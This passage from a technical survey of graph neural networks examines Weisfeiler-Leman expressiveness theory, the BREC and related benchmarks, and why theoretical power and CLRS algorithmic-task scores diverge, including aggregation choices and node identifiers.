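$$e(i,j) = \min_{i \le r \le j}\big[e(i,r-1) + e(r+1,j)\big] + w(i,j).$$

The answer for each stretch is the key $r$ that gives the minimum. The general block, FloydNet with hints, and G-ForgetNet (Bohde and colleagues) all score between 82% and 84% on this task, despite their different processors.

Mohsenvand tested whether the training data determines the solution by searching through short programs instead of training a network. The search covered 219,672 programs made from additions and minima over a middle item. Only six agreed with 200 small training inputs. All six were versions of the same recurrence, and they got all 66,560 answers in the official test right. The data and the basic operation are therefore enough to determine the solution, but gradually adjusting a network's weights does not find the right combination. However, Mohsenvand designed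 the set of programs with the solution in mind, so the search does not show that a machine could have found the recurrence without that help.

Maximum subarray, where the best networks score around 87%, appears similar. A network given the problem's recurrence as a fixed program solved it exactly. When the network had to learn which middle items the program should use, training only brought it to 46%.

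A large language model can now solve many of the same problems with no training on the benchmark. Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the first eight test inputs from each of eight CLRS tasks as text, with two worked examples each and no tools. The tasks included depth-first search, quickselect and Bellman-Ford. The model got the whole answer right on all 64 problems with 16 items and on 63 of the 64 with 64 items. It wrote between 3,759 and 23,575 tokens for each of the larger graph problems, while the general block takes about 90 milliseconds per answer on a laptop.

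## The Weisfeiler-Leman account and the benchmarks built on it

The theory of expressive power is mostly about which pairs of graphs a network can distinguish by giving them different outputs. Networks are usually compared with a colouring procedure that Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968 as a test for graph isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one turns it into the other. No known algorithm decides isomorphism in polynomial time for all graphs, but the colouring procedure settles most cases quickly.

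### Colour refinement

The one-dimensional test, 1-WL, starts by giving each node a colour that stands for its features. If the nodes have no features, they all start with the same colour. In each round, every node $v$ gets a new colour:

$$c^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\{\,c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(v)\,\}\!\}\Big).$$

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetitions count. HASH gives each different combination its own new colour. After each round, the test compares how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If the counts still agree when the colours stop splitting into finer groups, the test is inconclusive.

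One round of the test separates a path of four nodes from a star with one centre and three tips, because their neighbour counts differ. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one node with three.

The test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, even though only the ring is connected. All twelve nodes start white, and each has two white neighbours, so they all get the same new colour, say grey. In the next round, each grey node has two grey neighbours, so they all get the same colour again. This repeats in every round, so each graph always has six nodes of that one colour.

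1-WL also fails to distinguish any two graphs of equal size in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Such failures are rare among small graphs. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, ran 1-WL on 11.7 million graphs with ten nodes and found that it could not distinguish 83,074 of them (0.7%) from at least one other graph in the collection.

### Why message passing is no stronger

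Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, both proved that message passing cannot separate two graphs that 1-WL fails to separate. The proof shows that two nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds also have the same vector after $t$ steps of message passing:

1. At the start, nodes with the same colour have the same features, so the claim holds for $t = 0$.
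2. Suppose the claim holds after $t$ rounds, and nodes $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after round $t+1$. HASH never gives one colour to two different combinations. So $v$ and $w$ already had the same colour in round $t$, and the same colours occurred equally often among their neighbours.
3. By assumption, $v$ and $w$ then had the same vector after $t$ steps, and each neighbour of $v$ can be matched with a neighbour of $w$ that had the same vector.
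4. All nodes use the same message function, so matched neighbours send equal messages. The aggregation ignores their order, and all nodes use the same update function. Nodes $v$ and $w$ therefore get the same new vector.

If two graphs end with the same colour counts, they also end with the same multiset of vectors, so any readout that ignores the order of the nodes gives the same answer for both. This holds for all possible weights, so training cannot make a message-passing network separate the ring from the two triangles unless the nodes or edges have features that differ. No such network can therefore count triangles, because the ring has none and the other graph has two.

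Can message passing be as strong as 1-WL? Xu and colleagues proved that it can, given enough layers, if the aggregation, the update and the readout are all injective, meaning that they never turn two different inputs into the same output. The choice of aggregation matters here. Suppose one node has neighbours with the values 1 and 3, and another has neighbours with the values 1, 1, 3 and 3. The mean is 2 in both cases and the maximum is 3, but the sums are 4 and 8. A sum alone can still confuse other multisets, such as 1 and 3 with 2 and 2, so the network first has to transform the values with a suitable function. Xu and colleagues showed that such a function exists if the features come from a countable set and the number of neighbours is bounded. Their network GIN uses a sum for this reason:

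$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

where MLP is a small neural network and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number. This criterion ranks aggregations by how much information they preserve, not by how well they suit a particular algorithm.

Morris and colleagues proved a similar result for an even simpler network. For any given graph and number of rounds, some choice of weights reproduces the 1-WL colouring exactly, but the weights may depend on the graph.

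### Colouring pairs and triples

Stronger tests colour groups of nodes. For $k \ge 2$, the $k$-WL test colours every ordered tuple of $k$ nodes. A tuple's starting colour records which of its nodes are the same and which share an edge. In each round, the test replaces the node at one position with every node of the graph in turn and collects the colours of the resulting tuples, doing this separately for each position.

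A variant called the folklore test, or $k$-FWL, keeps together the colours that result from the same replacement node. For pairs, its update is

$$c^{(t)}(u,v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(u,v),\ \{\!\{\,\big(c^{(t-1)}(u,p),\ c^{(t-1)}(p,v)\big) : p \in V\,\}\!\}\Big),$$

where $V$ is the set of all nodes.

The ring and the triangles show why this helps. Let $u$ and $v$ be two nodes with an edge between them. In both graphs, the ordinary test on pairs finds that $u$ and $v$ each have two neighbours and three non-neighbours, so it cannot tell the graphs apart. The folklore test records how each node $p$ relates to $u$ and $v$ together. It separates the graphs after one round because $u$ and $v$ share a neighbour in a triangle but not in the ring.

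Because of these two versions, authors use the same number for tests of different strength. In the ordinary numbering, 1-WL and 2-WL are equally strong, and the folklore test on pairs is as strong as 3-WL. Wang and Zhang use the ordinary numbering for their benchmark, and "3-WL" has that meaning below. The cost rises steeply with each level. The table gives the cost of the folklore version, which reaches the same strength with smaller tuples:

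| Test | Folklore version | Colours for 64 nodes | Replacements examined per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL | On pairs | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| 4-WL | On triples | 262,144 | 16.8 million |
| 5-WL | On quadruples | 16.8 million | 1.07 billion |

From 3-WL on, each level is strictly stronger than the one before, as *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2024) sets out. But no level can distinguish all graphs, because Cai, Fürer and Immerman showed how to construct, for any $k$, two non-isomorphic graphs that $k$-WL cannot separate.

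Morris and colleagues also built networks on these higher tests. To save memory, their networks keep vectors for unordered sets of nodes instead of ordered tuples, which reduces the 262,144 triples of a 64-node graph to 41,664 sets. *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (2019) notes that this version is provably weaker than the test on tuples. Even so, a version that combined several levels predicted twelve molecular properties with an average error 54% lower than an ordinary GNN's, but it classified graphs only slightly better.

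### From separating graphs to computing functions

Researchers care about which graphs a network can separate partly because this determines which functions it can approximate. For example, *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (Ito, Koutra and Wiens, 2025) defines one network design as at least as expressive as another if it separates every pair of graphs that the other does, and relates this ordering to approximation.

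If a design gives two graphs the same output whatever its weights, it cannot approximate a function that has different values on them. The converse is easiest to see for a finite set of graphs in which, for every two graphs, some choice of weights gives different outputs. Networks with each of these choices can run side by side, and their combined outputs give every graph its own vector. An ordinary neural network can then learn to map each vector to any desired value. *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (2019) connected distinguishing graphs with approximating functions more generally.

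This construction amounts to a lookup table. It works for graphs of a fixed size $n$ without features because there are finitely many of them, although Wang and Zhang's search included 11.7 million graphs with only ten nodes each. It gives no values for graphs with $n+1$ nodes. *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) describes a more general theorem by Azizian and Lelarge, which also assumes graphs of $n$ nodes. Under this theorem, a design that can simulate $k$-WL on those graphs and apply arbitrary neural networks to the node vectors can approximate every function that requires no more than $k$-WL.

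An algorithm such as Bellman-Ford has to work for every $n$ with the same instructions. The corresponding property of a network is uniform expressibility, meaning that one set of weights computes the function on graphs of all sizes. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (2025) lists as a limitation that its theorems cover only the power to separate graphs, not uniform expressibility.

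### CSL, EXP and SR25

A proof gives an upper limit for a design, but an actual network may fall short of it. Researchers therefore built datasets of graphs that are hard to tell apart. Wang and Zhang describe the three most widely used:

| Dataset | Graphs | Essentially different graphs | Nodes | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 150 | 10 | 41 | 1-WL |
| EXP | 1,200 | 6 | 33–73 | 1-WL |
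| SR25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 3-WL |

CSL stands for circulant skip links. Each graph is a ring with extra links that skip a fixed number of nodes, and the graphs differ only in the length of the skip. The dataset has fifteen renumbered copies of each of ten graphs, and the network has to classify each copy by type.

EXP consists of 600 pairs of graphs. The two graphs in each pair have different cores, plus a second part that is identical in both and serves as noise. There are only three essentially different pairs of cores, so a network can solve the whole dataset by separating three cases. Li, Großmann and Wolf (2024) found in *Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations* that plain GIN separated none of the 600 pairs, as the theory predicts. When they gave each node one extra number, the size of its neighbourhood within a small radius, GIN separated them all.

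SR25 is much harder. In each of its fifteen graphs, every node has 12 neighbours, any two neighbouring nodes have 5 neighbours in common, and any other two nodes have 6. The network has to assign each graph to its own class, so a network no stronger than 3-WL gets one in fifteen right, or 6.67%. Some designs that go beyond 3-WL get 100%.

Most recent designs score close to 100% on CSL and EXP, and results on SR25 tend to be either 6.67% or 100%. Two designs that both fall between 1-WL and 3-WL can therefore have identical scores on all three datasets even though they differ in strength.

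### BREC: 400 pairs in four groups

Wang and Zhang built BREC to fill this gap. It has 800 different graphs in 400 pairs, none of which 1-WL can separate:

| Group | Pairs | Graphs | Pairs that 3-WL separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | Ten-node graphs from the search of 11.7 million | 60 |
| Regular | 140 | 50 pairs of ordinary regular graphs and 90 of more symmetrical kinds | 50 |
| Extension | 100 | Graphs between 1-WL and 3-WL in difficulty | 100 |
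| CFI | 100 | Graphs of up to 198 nodes, built by the method of Cai, Fürer and Immerman | 60 |

Of the 40 CFI pairs on which 3-WL fails, 4-WL separates 20.

The procedure differs from an ordinary benchmark because it trains a new network for each pair. The two graphs go through the same network, which produces an output vector for each, and training minimises

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \frac{f(G)\cdot f(H)}{\lVert f(G)\rVert\,\lVert f(H)\rVert}\right).$$

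The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, so training pushes them apart until the angle is at least 90 degrees. There are no separate test graphs. Theorems about expressive power concern whether any suitable weights exist, and training is a search for them. Training helped some designs far more than others. A network called DS-GNN separated 80 pairs with random weights and 222 after training, while NGNN separated 166 either way.

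### Real differences and numerical noise

Computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. A network can therefore give slightly different outputs for two copies of the same graph with different numbering. Wang and Zhang use a statistical test to separate such noise from real differences. They make $q = 32$ randomly renumbered copies of each graph and compute the difference $d_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i)$ between the outputs for each pair of copies. From the mean difference $\bar d$ and the covariance matrix $S$, which measures how much the differences scatter, they calculate

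$$T^2 = q\,\bar d^{\top} S^{-1}\, \bar d.$$

If the output were a single number, $T^2$ would be $32 \times (\text{mean difference}/\text{standard deviation})^2$. A mean difference of 0.001 would give $T^2 = 320{,}000$ if the standard deviation were 0.00001, but only 0.32 if it were 0.01. BREC networks output 16 numbers, for which the usual 95% level corresponds to a threshold of 72.34. A pair counts as separated only if its $T^2$ is above this threshold and the same calculation on two sets of copies of one graph gives a value below it.

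This precaution makes a large difference. With a rule that counted any difference above 0.0001, a network called PPGN appeared to separate 392 of the 400 pairs, but the same rule wrongly separated 189 graphs from renumbered copies of themselves. With the statistical test, PPGN separated 233 pairs. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they added 400 pairs of isomorphic graphs to BREC. When they gave the nodes features computed from eigenvectors of a matrix of the graph, GIN wrongly treated 30 of these pairs as different, which they attribute to numerical inaccuracy.

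The full procedure takes a lot of computation, especially for highly symmetrical graphs. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) reports results for only the first 260 of the 400 pairs because its fixed computing budget did not cover the rest.

### From 70% to 99.8%

Wang and Zhang tested 16 GNN designs and several procedures without learning. The best network was I²-GNN, which examines the neighbourhood of each node separately. It separated 281 pairs, or 70.2%, and they considered the benchmark far from saturated. *FloydNet* later raised the highest score to 399 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs separated:

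| Method | All pairs (400) | CFI (100) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | Basic (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graphormer | 79 (19.8%) | 10 | 12 | 41 | 16 |
| PPGN | 233 (58.2%) | 23 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| I²-GNN | 281 (70.2%) | 21 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 3-WL test | 270 (67.5%) | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| FloydNet | 270 (67.5%) | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| 3-FloydNet | 380 (95.0%) | 80 | 140 | 100 | 60 |
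| 4-FloydNet | 399 (99.8%) | 99 | 140 | 100 | 60 |

PPGN is as strong as 3-WL in theory, but it separated 37 fewer pairs than 3-WL, all in the CFI group. Wang and Zhang point to the large radius of these graphs, across which information has to travel. The 3-WL test separates 193 pairs after one round and needs five rounds to reach its total of 270. A network that imitates the test needs at least five layers to separate the same pairs, and more layers can make training harder.

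FloydNet, which keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes, distinguished the same graph pairs in BREC as 3-WL, not just the same number. A proof like the one for 1-WL shows that FloydNet cannot separate graphs that 3-WL cannot. The agreement on BREC is evidence that trained networks can reach this limit, but it does not show that the two are equivalent on all graphs. FloydNet's attention takes a weighted average, which is the same for any number of identical items, while 3-WL counts them.

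The higher-order versions, 3-FloydNet and 4-FloydNet, keep vectors for triples and quadruples, and can distinguish at most the graphs that 4-WL and 5-WL can, respectively. Each matched its corresponding test on every BREC pair. Both need too much computing power and memory for most uses. A graph of 198 nodes, the largest size in BREC, has about 1.5 billion quadruples. Adding features computed from the neighbourhoods of nodes to the pair version improved its score with fewer computing resources. That combination separated 326 pairs, because the features helped with regular graphs and the pair vectors helped with CFI graphs.

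### What a BREC score certifies

When a network passes the test on a pair of graphs, its design can separate them using weights trained for that pair. A pass can refute a supposed limit, since a design that separates even one pair on which 3-WL fails is not bounded by 3-WL. A failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be the design, too few layers or unsuccessful training.

BREC can also test theoretical predictions about individual pairs of graphs. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a feature based on the shortest cycles through each edge and proves that it cannot separate graphs with a certain kind of regularity. The proof applies to 90 BREC pairs, and the network using this feature separated none of them.

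A BREC score of 70% summarises 400 separate training runs, one for each pair of graphs and each ending with its own weights. No network had to work on a graph outside its own pair, so the score is no evidence that a network can learn a rule that applies to many graphs. Wang and Zhang chose this procedure because a single classifier with 800 classes could fail for reasons other than expressive power. FloydNet's BREC and CLRS results also come from differently configured networks. The BREC networks kept only two numbers per pair of nodes and lacked some components of the version used for the CLRS algorithms.

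High scores do not require learning. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) compared the graphs in each pair by fixed quantities, such as the graph's radius and the average time a random walk takes to get from one node to another and back. These quantities separated more pairs than any GNN in its comparison, though the comparison did not include the higher-order versions of FloydNet. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) tested its method on BREC with random, untrained parameters.

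Suitable input features can also help a network separate graphs that 1-WL cannot. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) labelled each edge with its effective resistance, the electrical resistance between its ends if every edge were a one-ohm resistor. One layer of message passing then separated most of the BREC pairs that are difficult only for 1-WL. The label also separates the ring from the two triangles, since an edge has a resistance of 5/6 ohm in the ring and 2/3 ohm in a triangle.

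### One network for many graphs

Counting tasks come closer to testing a general rule, because a single network has to give the right number for many different graphs. *FloydNet* reports errors of at most 0.001 in counting various kinds of cycles, compared with 0.146 to 0.600 for ordinary message passing. Achieving this took more training data as well as expressive power. On tasks with one count for the whole graph, FloydNet at first overfitted its training graphs and had errors of 0.005 to 0.01 on new ones. The errors fell almost to zero after its designers generated a larger training set of 50,000 graphs.

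*Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks can recognise properties of directed graphs. Its 16 properties include transitivity (if edges lead from $u$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $w$, another leads from $u$ to $w$) and being a function (each node has exactly one outgoing edge). Two of the 16, partial order and non-strict order, have identical definitions, so only 15 are distinct.

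Random sampling would almost never produce examples of some properties. Only about one in $10^{41}$ directed graphs on 13 nodes is a total order, which ranks all nodes in a single sequence. Che and colleagues therefore wrote each property in Alloy, a formal specification language whose software can generate graphs with that property. They produced 352 datasets, most with 10,000 graphs, half of which have the property. Networks train on graphs of one size and are tested on graphs with one to ten more nodes.

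In half of the datasets, the graphs without the property are random. In the other half, each one differs from a graph with the property by only one or two edges. This gives three tests:

| Test | Training graphs without the property | Test graphs without the property |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Random | Random |
| Sensitivity | Nearly right | Nearly right |
| Robustness | Random | Nearly right |

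The score is the accuracy averaged over the ten test sizes, with more weight on larger graphs, so guessing gives about 0.5. Che and colleagues compared nine readouts, keeping the message-passing layers the same.

Most readouts did well on generalisability and were nearly perfect on properties related to functions, but their robustness scores for those properties fell to around 0.5. A likely reason is that random graphs are too easy to reject. A function on eight nodes has eight edges, while a directed graph with half of all possible edges has 32. A network that has learned only that functions have few edges will also accept a graph with seven or nine edges.

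Sensitivity varied widely between properties. Almost every readout detected whether each node has an incoming edge, but the best score for transitivity was about 0.65, and all nine scored around 0.5 on total orders. No readout was best throughout, and each one's average score over all properties and tests was within 4% of the mean.

Lack of expressive power does not explain the result for total orders. A total order on $n$ nodes, including an edge from each node to itself, has exactly $n(n+1)/2$ edges. Adding or removing any one edge destroys the property, so each nearly right graph has one edge too many or too few. Message passing with a sum readout can count nodes and edges, which is enough to separate every such pair. But all the training graphs have the same number of nodes, so a network can succeed on them by learning one fixed number of edges. That number is 55 for ten nodes and 66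 for eleven, and graphs of a single size don't show how it grows.

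## Where theoretical power and task scores part

Suppose a network has to compute each node's distance from node A on a ring of six nodes, A to F. The correct distances are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Without node features, message passing gives all six nodes the same vector, so the network can only give the same answer for every node.

Marking A removes the obstacle. After one round of colour refinement (1-WL), B and F differ from the rest because they have a marked neighbour. After two rounds, C and E differ from D. B and F still share a colour, as do C and E, but the nodes in each pair are equally far from A.

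### Marking the source

Wittig and colleagues prove that no message-passing network can approximate shortest-path distances on weighted graphs unless the source node is marked. When it is marked, any two nodes that end with the same colour are the same distance from the source, so a suitable network can approximate the distances as closely as desired, at least on graphs of one fixed size with edge weights in a bounded range.

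The counterexample joins two triangles by an edge of weight 5. In each triangle, the two edges that touch the joining edge have weight 1 and the third has weight 3. Each corner away from the join is at distance 2 from the other such corner in its triangle and distance 7 from the two in the other triangle. Without a mark, all four of these corners get the same vector.

They also tested this by training. Two networks learned two rounds of Bellman-Ford on small path graphs. One received a mark on the source and the other did not. The error at a node with true distance $x$ and predicted distance $h$ was $|h-x|/(x+1)$, and the table gives its average over random graphs with about six neighbours per node:

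| Nodes | Source not marked | Source marked |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.9725 | 0.0035 |
| 256 | 0.9896 | 0.0033 |
| 1,024 | 0.9948 | 0.0030 |

A network would get an error just below 1 by answering zero everywhere. The unmarked network also failed on its own training graphs, with a training loss of 28.5 compared with 2.1, so its problem was not generalisation.

The experiment confirms the theorem, but the comparison is uneven because without the mark, the input does not specify where the paths start, and even a person could not answer. The four corners in the counterexample are mirror images of one another, so no level of the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy would separate them.

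Spanning trees are a better example of a real limit, because the total weight of a minimum spanning tree does not depend on any source. Wittig and colleagues compare the two joined triangles with a ring of six nodes that has one heavy chord. Every node in one graph has a counterpart in the other with the same edge weights around it, and 1-WL cannot separate the graphs. But the minimum spanning tree weighs 9 in the triangles, where every spanning tree includes the edge of weight 5, and 7 in the ring, where the chord can be left out. Message passing therefore cannot give the right answer for both graphs, even though the input contains everything needed to compute it.

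Marking a single node does not always help. Wittig and colleagues construct two graphs of 14 nodes, with tree weights of 39 and 31, that remain indistinguishable for some placements of the mark. Marking every node in turn and combining the results is enough. The smaller pair shows why. If the network ignores edges heavier than 3 and spreads the mark along the others, the mark reaches three nodes in the joined triangles and six in the ring, so the network can detect that only the triangles need the heavy edge. This takes one run of the network for every node.

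### Why 1-WL does not explain low CLRS scores

In CLRS-30, Veličković and colleagues mark the source node in tasks such as Bellman-Ford, give every node its own position feature, and by default let every node exchange messages with every other node. The inputs therefore rarely look like a ring of unmarked nodes.

Positions alone can separate the ring of six nodes from two triangles. If the nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order around the ring, and nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one of the triangles, then node 1 has neighbours 2 and 6 in the ring but 2 and 3 in the triangles, so its vector can differ after one step. With enough steps and large enough vectors, a node can collect the complete list of edges. Much of this information arrives sooner when all nodes exchange messages and each message includes information about the pair of nodes exchanging it.

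The full message-passing network of 2022 was perfect at depth-first search on 16 nodes but nearly always wrong on 64. A limit on which graphs it can separate would also affect small graphs, and giving each node a different position removes that limit at both sizes. Low CLRS scores are therefore not evidence that a network is limited by the 1-WL bound, and a design that separates more unlabelled graphs will not necessarily score higher on the benchmark. Other theoretical limits may still matter, such as the fixed size of node vectors on Floyd-Warshall.

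Some tasks require a way to distinguish nodes. A maximal independent set on the unmarked six-node ring has two or three nodes. A network that gives every node the same answer selects all of them or none, and both are wrong. SALSA-CLRS's version of this task therefore depends on the random numbers that the benchmark supplies with the input.

### What identifiers cost

Numbering the nodes creates a new difficulty, because the network has to learn that different numberings can describe the same graph. A network without identifiers treats them all alike by construction. The ring of six can be numbered in 60 different ways, and the two triangles in 10. Sixteen nodes have about 21 trillion orderings, and the standard CLRS training set has 1,000 samples.

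*On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof et al., 2024) analyses randomly drawn node identifiers. It calls a network invariant if its output does not change when new identifiers are drawn. The paper proves that a network can be invariant on one set of graphs and not on another, so a network that is invariant on all its training graphs may not be invariant on the test graphs.

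Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that making every layer invariant to the identifiers removes their benefit, since the network can then compute only what ordinary message passing computes without them. The intermediate layers therefore have to depend on the identifiers, and only the final answer should be invariant. To find triangles, for example, each node can send its identifier to its neighbours, who then pass on the lists they have received. If a neighbour's list contains another of the node's own neighbours, the node is in a triangle. The lists change with every new draw of identifiers, but the answer does not. Three layers are enough to go beyond 1-WL in this way.

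Their training method, SIRI, runs the network on the same graph with two random sets of identifiers. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the node vectors after the last layer before the classifier, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathrm{MSE}(H_1, H_2),$$

where the second term is the mean squared difference between them. Earlier work had simply drawn new identifiers for every run and relied on the network to learn that their values did not matter.

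Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared the methods on the question of whether a node belongs to a triangle. The graphs had 100 nodes and grew one node at a time. In the training graphs each new node brought two edges, and in the harder test it brought three. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Node features | Two edges per new node | Three edges per new node |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all nodes | 75.4 | 53.7 |
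| New random identifiers in every run | 74.9 | 57.0 |
| Random identifiers with SIRI | 88.5 | 78.2 |

The first network cannot detect triangles, so its 75% must come from guessing the more common answer or from clues such as a node's degree. Random identifiers gave the network the power to solve the task, but adding them alone, with ordinary training, brought almost no improvement. The researchers replaced each node's identifier 10,000 times and found that the prediction hardly ever changed. The network had learned to ignore the identifiers rather than memorise them.

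The CLRS library uses positions to break ties in many tasks, so a network should not be fully invariant to them. It has to respond to their order without depending on their exact values. Mahdavi and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, trained with sorted random positions, which change the values but keep the order. This helped only a little on depth-first search, so most of the errors on that task either had other causes or persisted despite the randomisation.

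Mohsenvand builds the requirement into the network instead. The cold block receives positions only through comparisons, and a short proof shows that replacing the positions with any other numbers in the same order cannot change its answer. The network therefore needs no training on varied positions to be independent of their spacing. It can still use their order to follow the benchmark's rule for ties.

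### Sum against maximum

The theory of expressive power and the CLRS results conflict most clearly over aggregation. By the standard of 1-WL, a sum is better than a maximum because it can preserve how often each message occurs. With identical node features, a network that uses a maximum cannot distinguish a path of four nodes from a star of four. Yet when Veličković and colleagues tried a sum in their message-passing network as a sanity check, it did worse than the maximum on every task. They mention this in one sentence and give no scores for the sum.

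*Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021), a survey, also recommends the maximum for algorithmic tasks and notes that this contradicts the more common advice. It gives two reasons. Many algorithms make local choices, such as which neighbour comes before a node on the shortest path, and a maximum makes these choices directly. A maximum is also more stable as the number of neighbours grows.

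*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) develops the first reason. The small networks inside a GNN can extend a linear function beyond the range of their training data, but they usually fail to extend a curved one. With minimum aggregation, they need to learn only the linear message $d_u + w_{uv}$ to compute shortest paths. Maximum aggregation also works if the messages are negated. With sum aggregation, the small networks have to compute the minimum themselves, which requires curved functions. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) had already proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a network needs fewer training examples when its structure matches the algorithm more closely.

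A node that sums its neighbours' messages can approximate a minimum. If each neighbour with candidate distance $d$ sends $e^{-10d}$, the node can add the messages to get $S$ and compute $-\tfrac{1}{10}\ln S$. For candidates of 0.9 and 1.3 the result is 0.898, close to the correct 0.9. But 15 candidates of 0.9 give 0.63, and 63 of them give 0.49. Weights can be chosen to approximate the minimum for any fixed number of neighbours, but the same weights become less accurate as neighbours are added. A larger factor than 10 would reduce the error, though training on small graphs does little to favour one.

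The second reason is the stability of the result's size. When all nodes exchange messages, a sum combines four times as many on the 64-node test graphs as on the 16-node training graphs. A maximum ignores messages from irrelevant nodes as long as they are smaller than the best message, whereas any nonzero message changes a sum. An average error of 0.01 in each irrelevant message adds up to about 0.15 on the training graphs and 0.6 on the test graphs.

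In the 2019 shortest-path experiment described earlier, the sum was already well behind the maximum on graphs of the training size, and the mean fell far behind on larger graphs. A poor match with the algorithm explains both results better than growth in the size of the sum does. If growth were the whole problem, the sum should have done well at the training size, and the mean, which does not grow, should have done well on larger graphs.

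Scaling oversized sums back repaired many of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's failing breadth-first search networks, though, so growth does cause failures of its own. Both explanations are at least partly right. The 2022 result doesn't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would require CLRS runs that divide the sum by the number of messages.

Wittig and colleagues give a theoretical version of the second explanation. Their guarantee for larger graphs requires every possible graph to be close to one in a finite training set, with "close" defined so that close graphs get similar outputs. A network that sums its messages can compute a node's degree, and in a complete graph, where every node has an edge to every other, the degree grows without limit as the graph gets larger. Complete graphs of very different sizes must then be far apart, so no finite training set can include a graph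 close to each of them. Mean aggregation, maximum aggregation and suitably normalised sums do not have this problem.

The sum fails the condition because it can count neighbours, the same ability that makes it more expressive. 1-WL counts neighbours in its first round, so any design that can represent everything 1-WL distinguishes also fails the condition when degrees are unlimited. Such a network may still generalise, but this guarantee does not cover it. Complete graphs matter for CLRS because its default networks connect all nodes.

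Position features are a likely reason that taking a maximum does not hurt performance on CLRS, even though it loses the number of messages. Every node has a different position, so all messages can differ, and different entries of a vector can record which nodes have sent one. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* trains its networks without positions. In one of its tasks, the network builds a graph by adding edges, and all nodes and edges start with identical features. The paper reports that a maximum makes different states look the same in this task. Its search over settings selected a sum for that task and a maximum for breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman-Ford and Prim. Which aggregation works better therefore depends on what the input features already distinguish and what the algorithm has to compute.

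### A theorem that predicts what a network can learn

Theory predicts task results much better when the tested network meets the theorem's assumptions. Mohsenvand gives an example using constraint problems, in which the network must decide whether a set of variables can be given values that satisfy every constraint.

Two-colouring is the problem of deciding whether each node of a graph can be coloured red or blue so that neighbours always differ. In 2-SAT, the variables are true or false, and each constraint requires at least one of two statements to be true, such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false". Each parity equation over three variables specifies whether a sum such as $x + y + z$ is even or odd, where each variable is 0 or 1.

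A class of constraint problems has bounded width if checking small groups of variables for consistency always detects when an instance has no solution. Barto proved that for such a class it is enough to check pairs of variables through a third. The procedure records which pairs of values are impossible. It rules out $x = a$ together with $y = b$ if some third variable $z$ has no value compatible with both. If it rules out every combination of values for some pair of variables, the instance has no solution.

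A triangle with nodes $x$, $y$ and $z$ shows how this works for two-colouring. The edge between $x$ and $y$ rules out giving them the same colour. If $x$ is red and $y$ is blue, a red $z$ conflicts with $x$ and a blue $z$ conflicts with $y$, so this combination is impossible too. The opposite combination fails in the same way. This rules out all four combinations for $x$ and $y$, so the triangle has no two-colouring.

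This procedure can miss a contradiction in a set of parity equations. For example, suppose each of the twelve edges of a cube has a variable, and the three variables that meet at a corner must have an even sum at seven corners and an odd sum at the eighth. Adding all eight equations counts each variable twice, so the left side is even but the right side is odd, and the equations have no solution. Any seven of them do have a solution, so no smaller group contains the contradiction. A short program can find it by ordinary elimination, so parity equations are hard only for methods that check small groups.

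Mohsenvand's theorem applies this distinction to networks that keep a state for every pair of items and receive no positions. If a class has bounded width, a cold block with one fixed set of weights can decide it on instances of every size, because each pass can carry out one round of the procedure. No such network can decide a class without bounded width, whatever its weights or number of passes, even with a different network for each size. Constraints on three or more variables each need their own item in the input. The impossibility half of the theorem relies on a result of Atserias, Bulatov and Dawar, who built solvable and unsolvable instances that the folklore Weisfeiler-Leman test on pairs cannot separate.

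2-SAT and two-colouring have bounded width. Mohsenvand trained three cold blocks on each, with only yes or no answers as targets. The training instances had at most 16 variables for 2-SAT and 32 for two-colouring. At 500 variables, the blocks answered every test instance correctly, except that one block missed one 2-SAT instance. Half the instances had no solution, so a block that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%.

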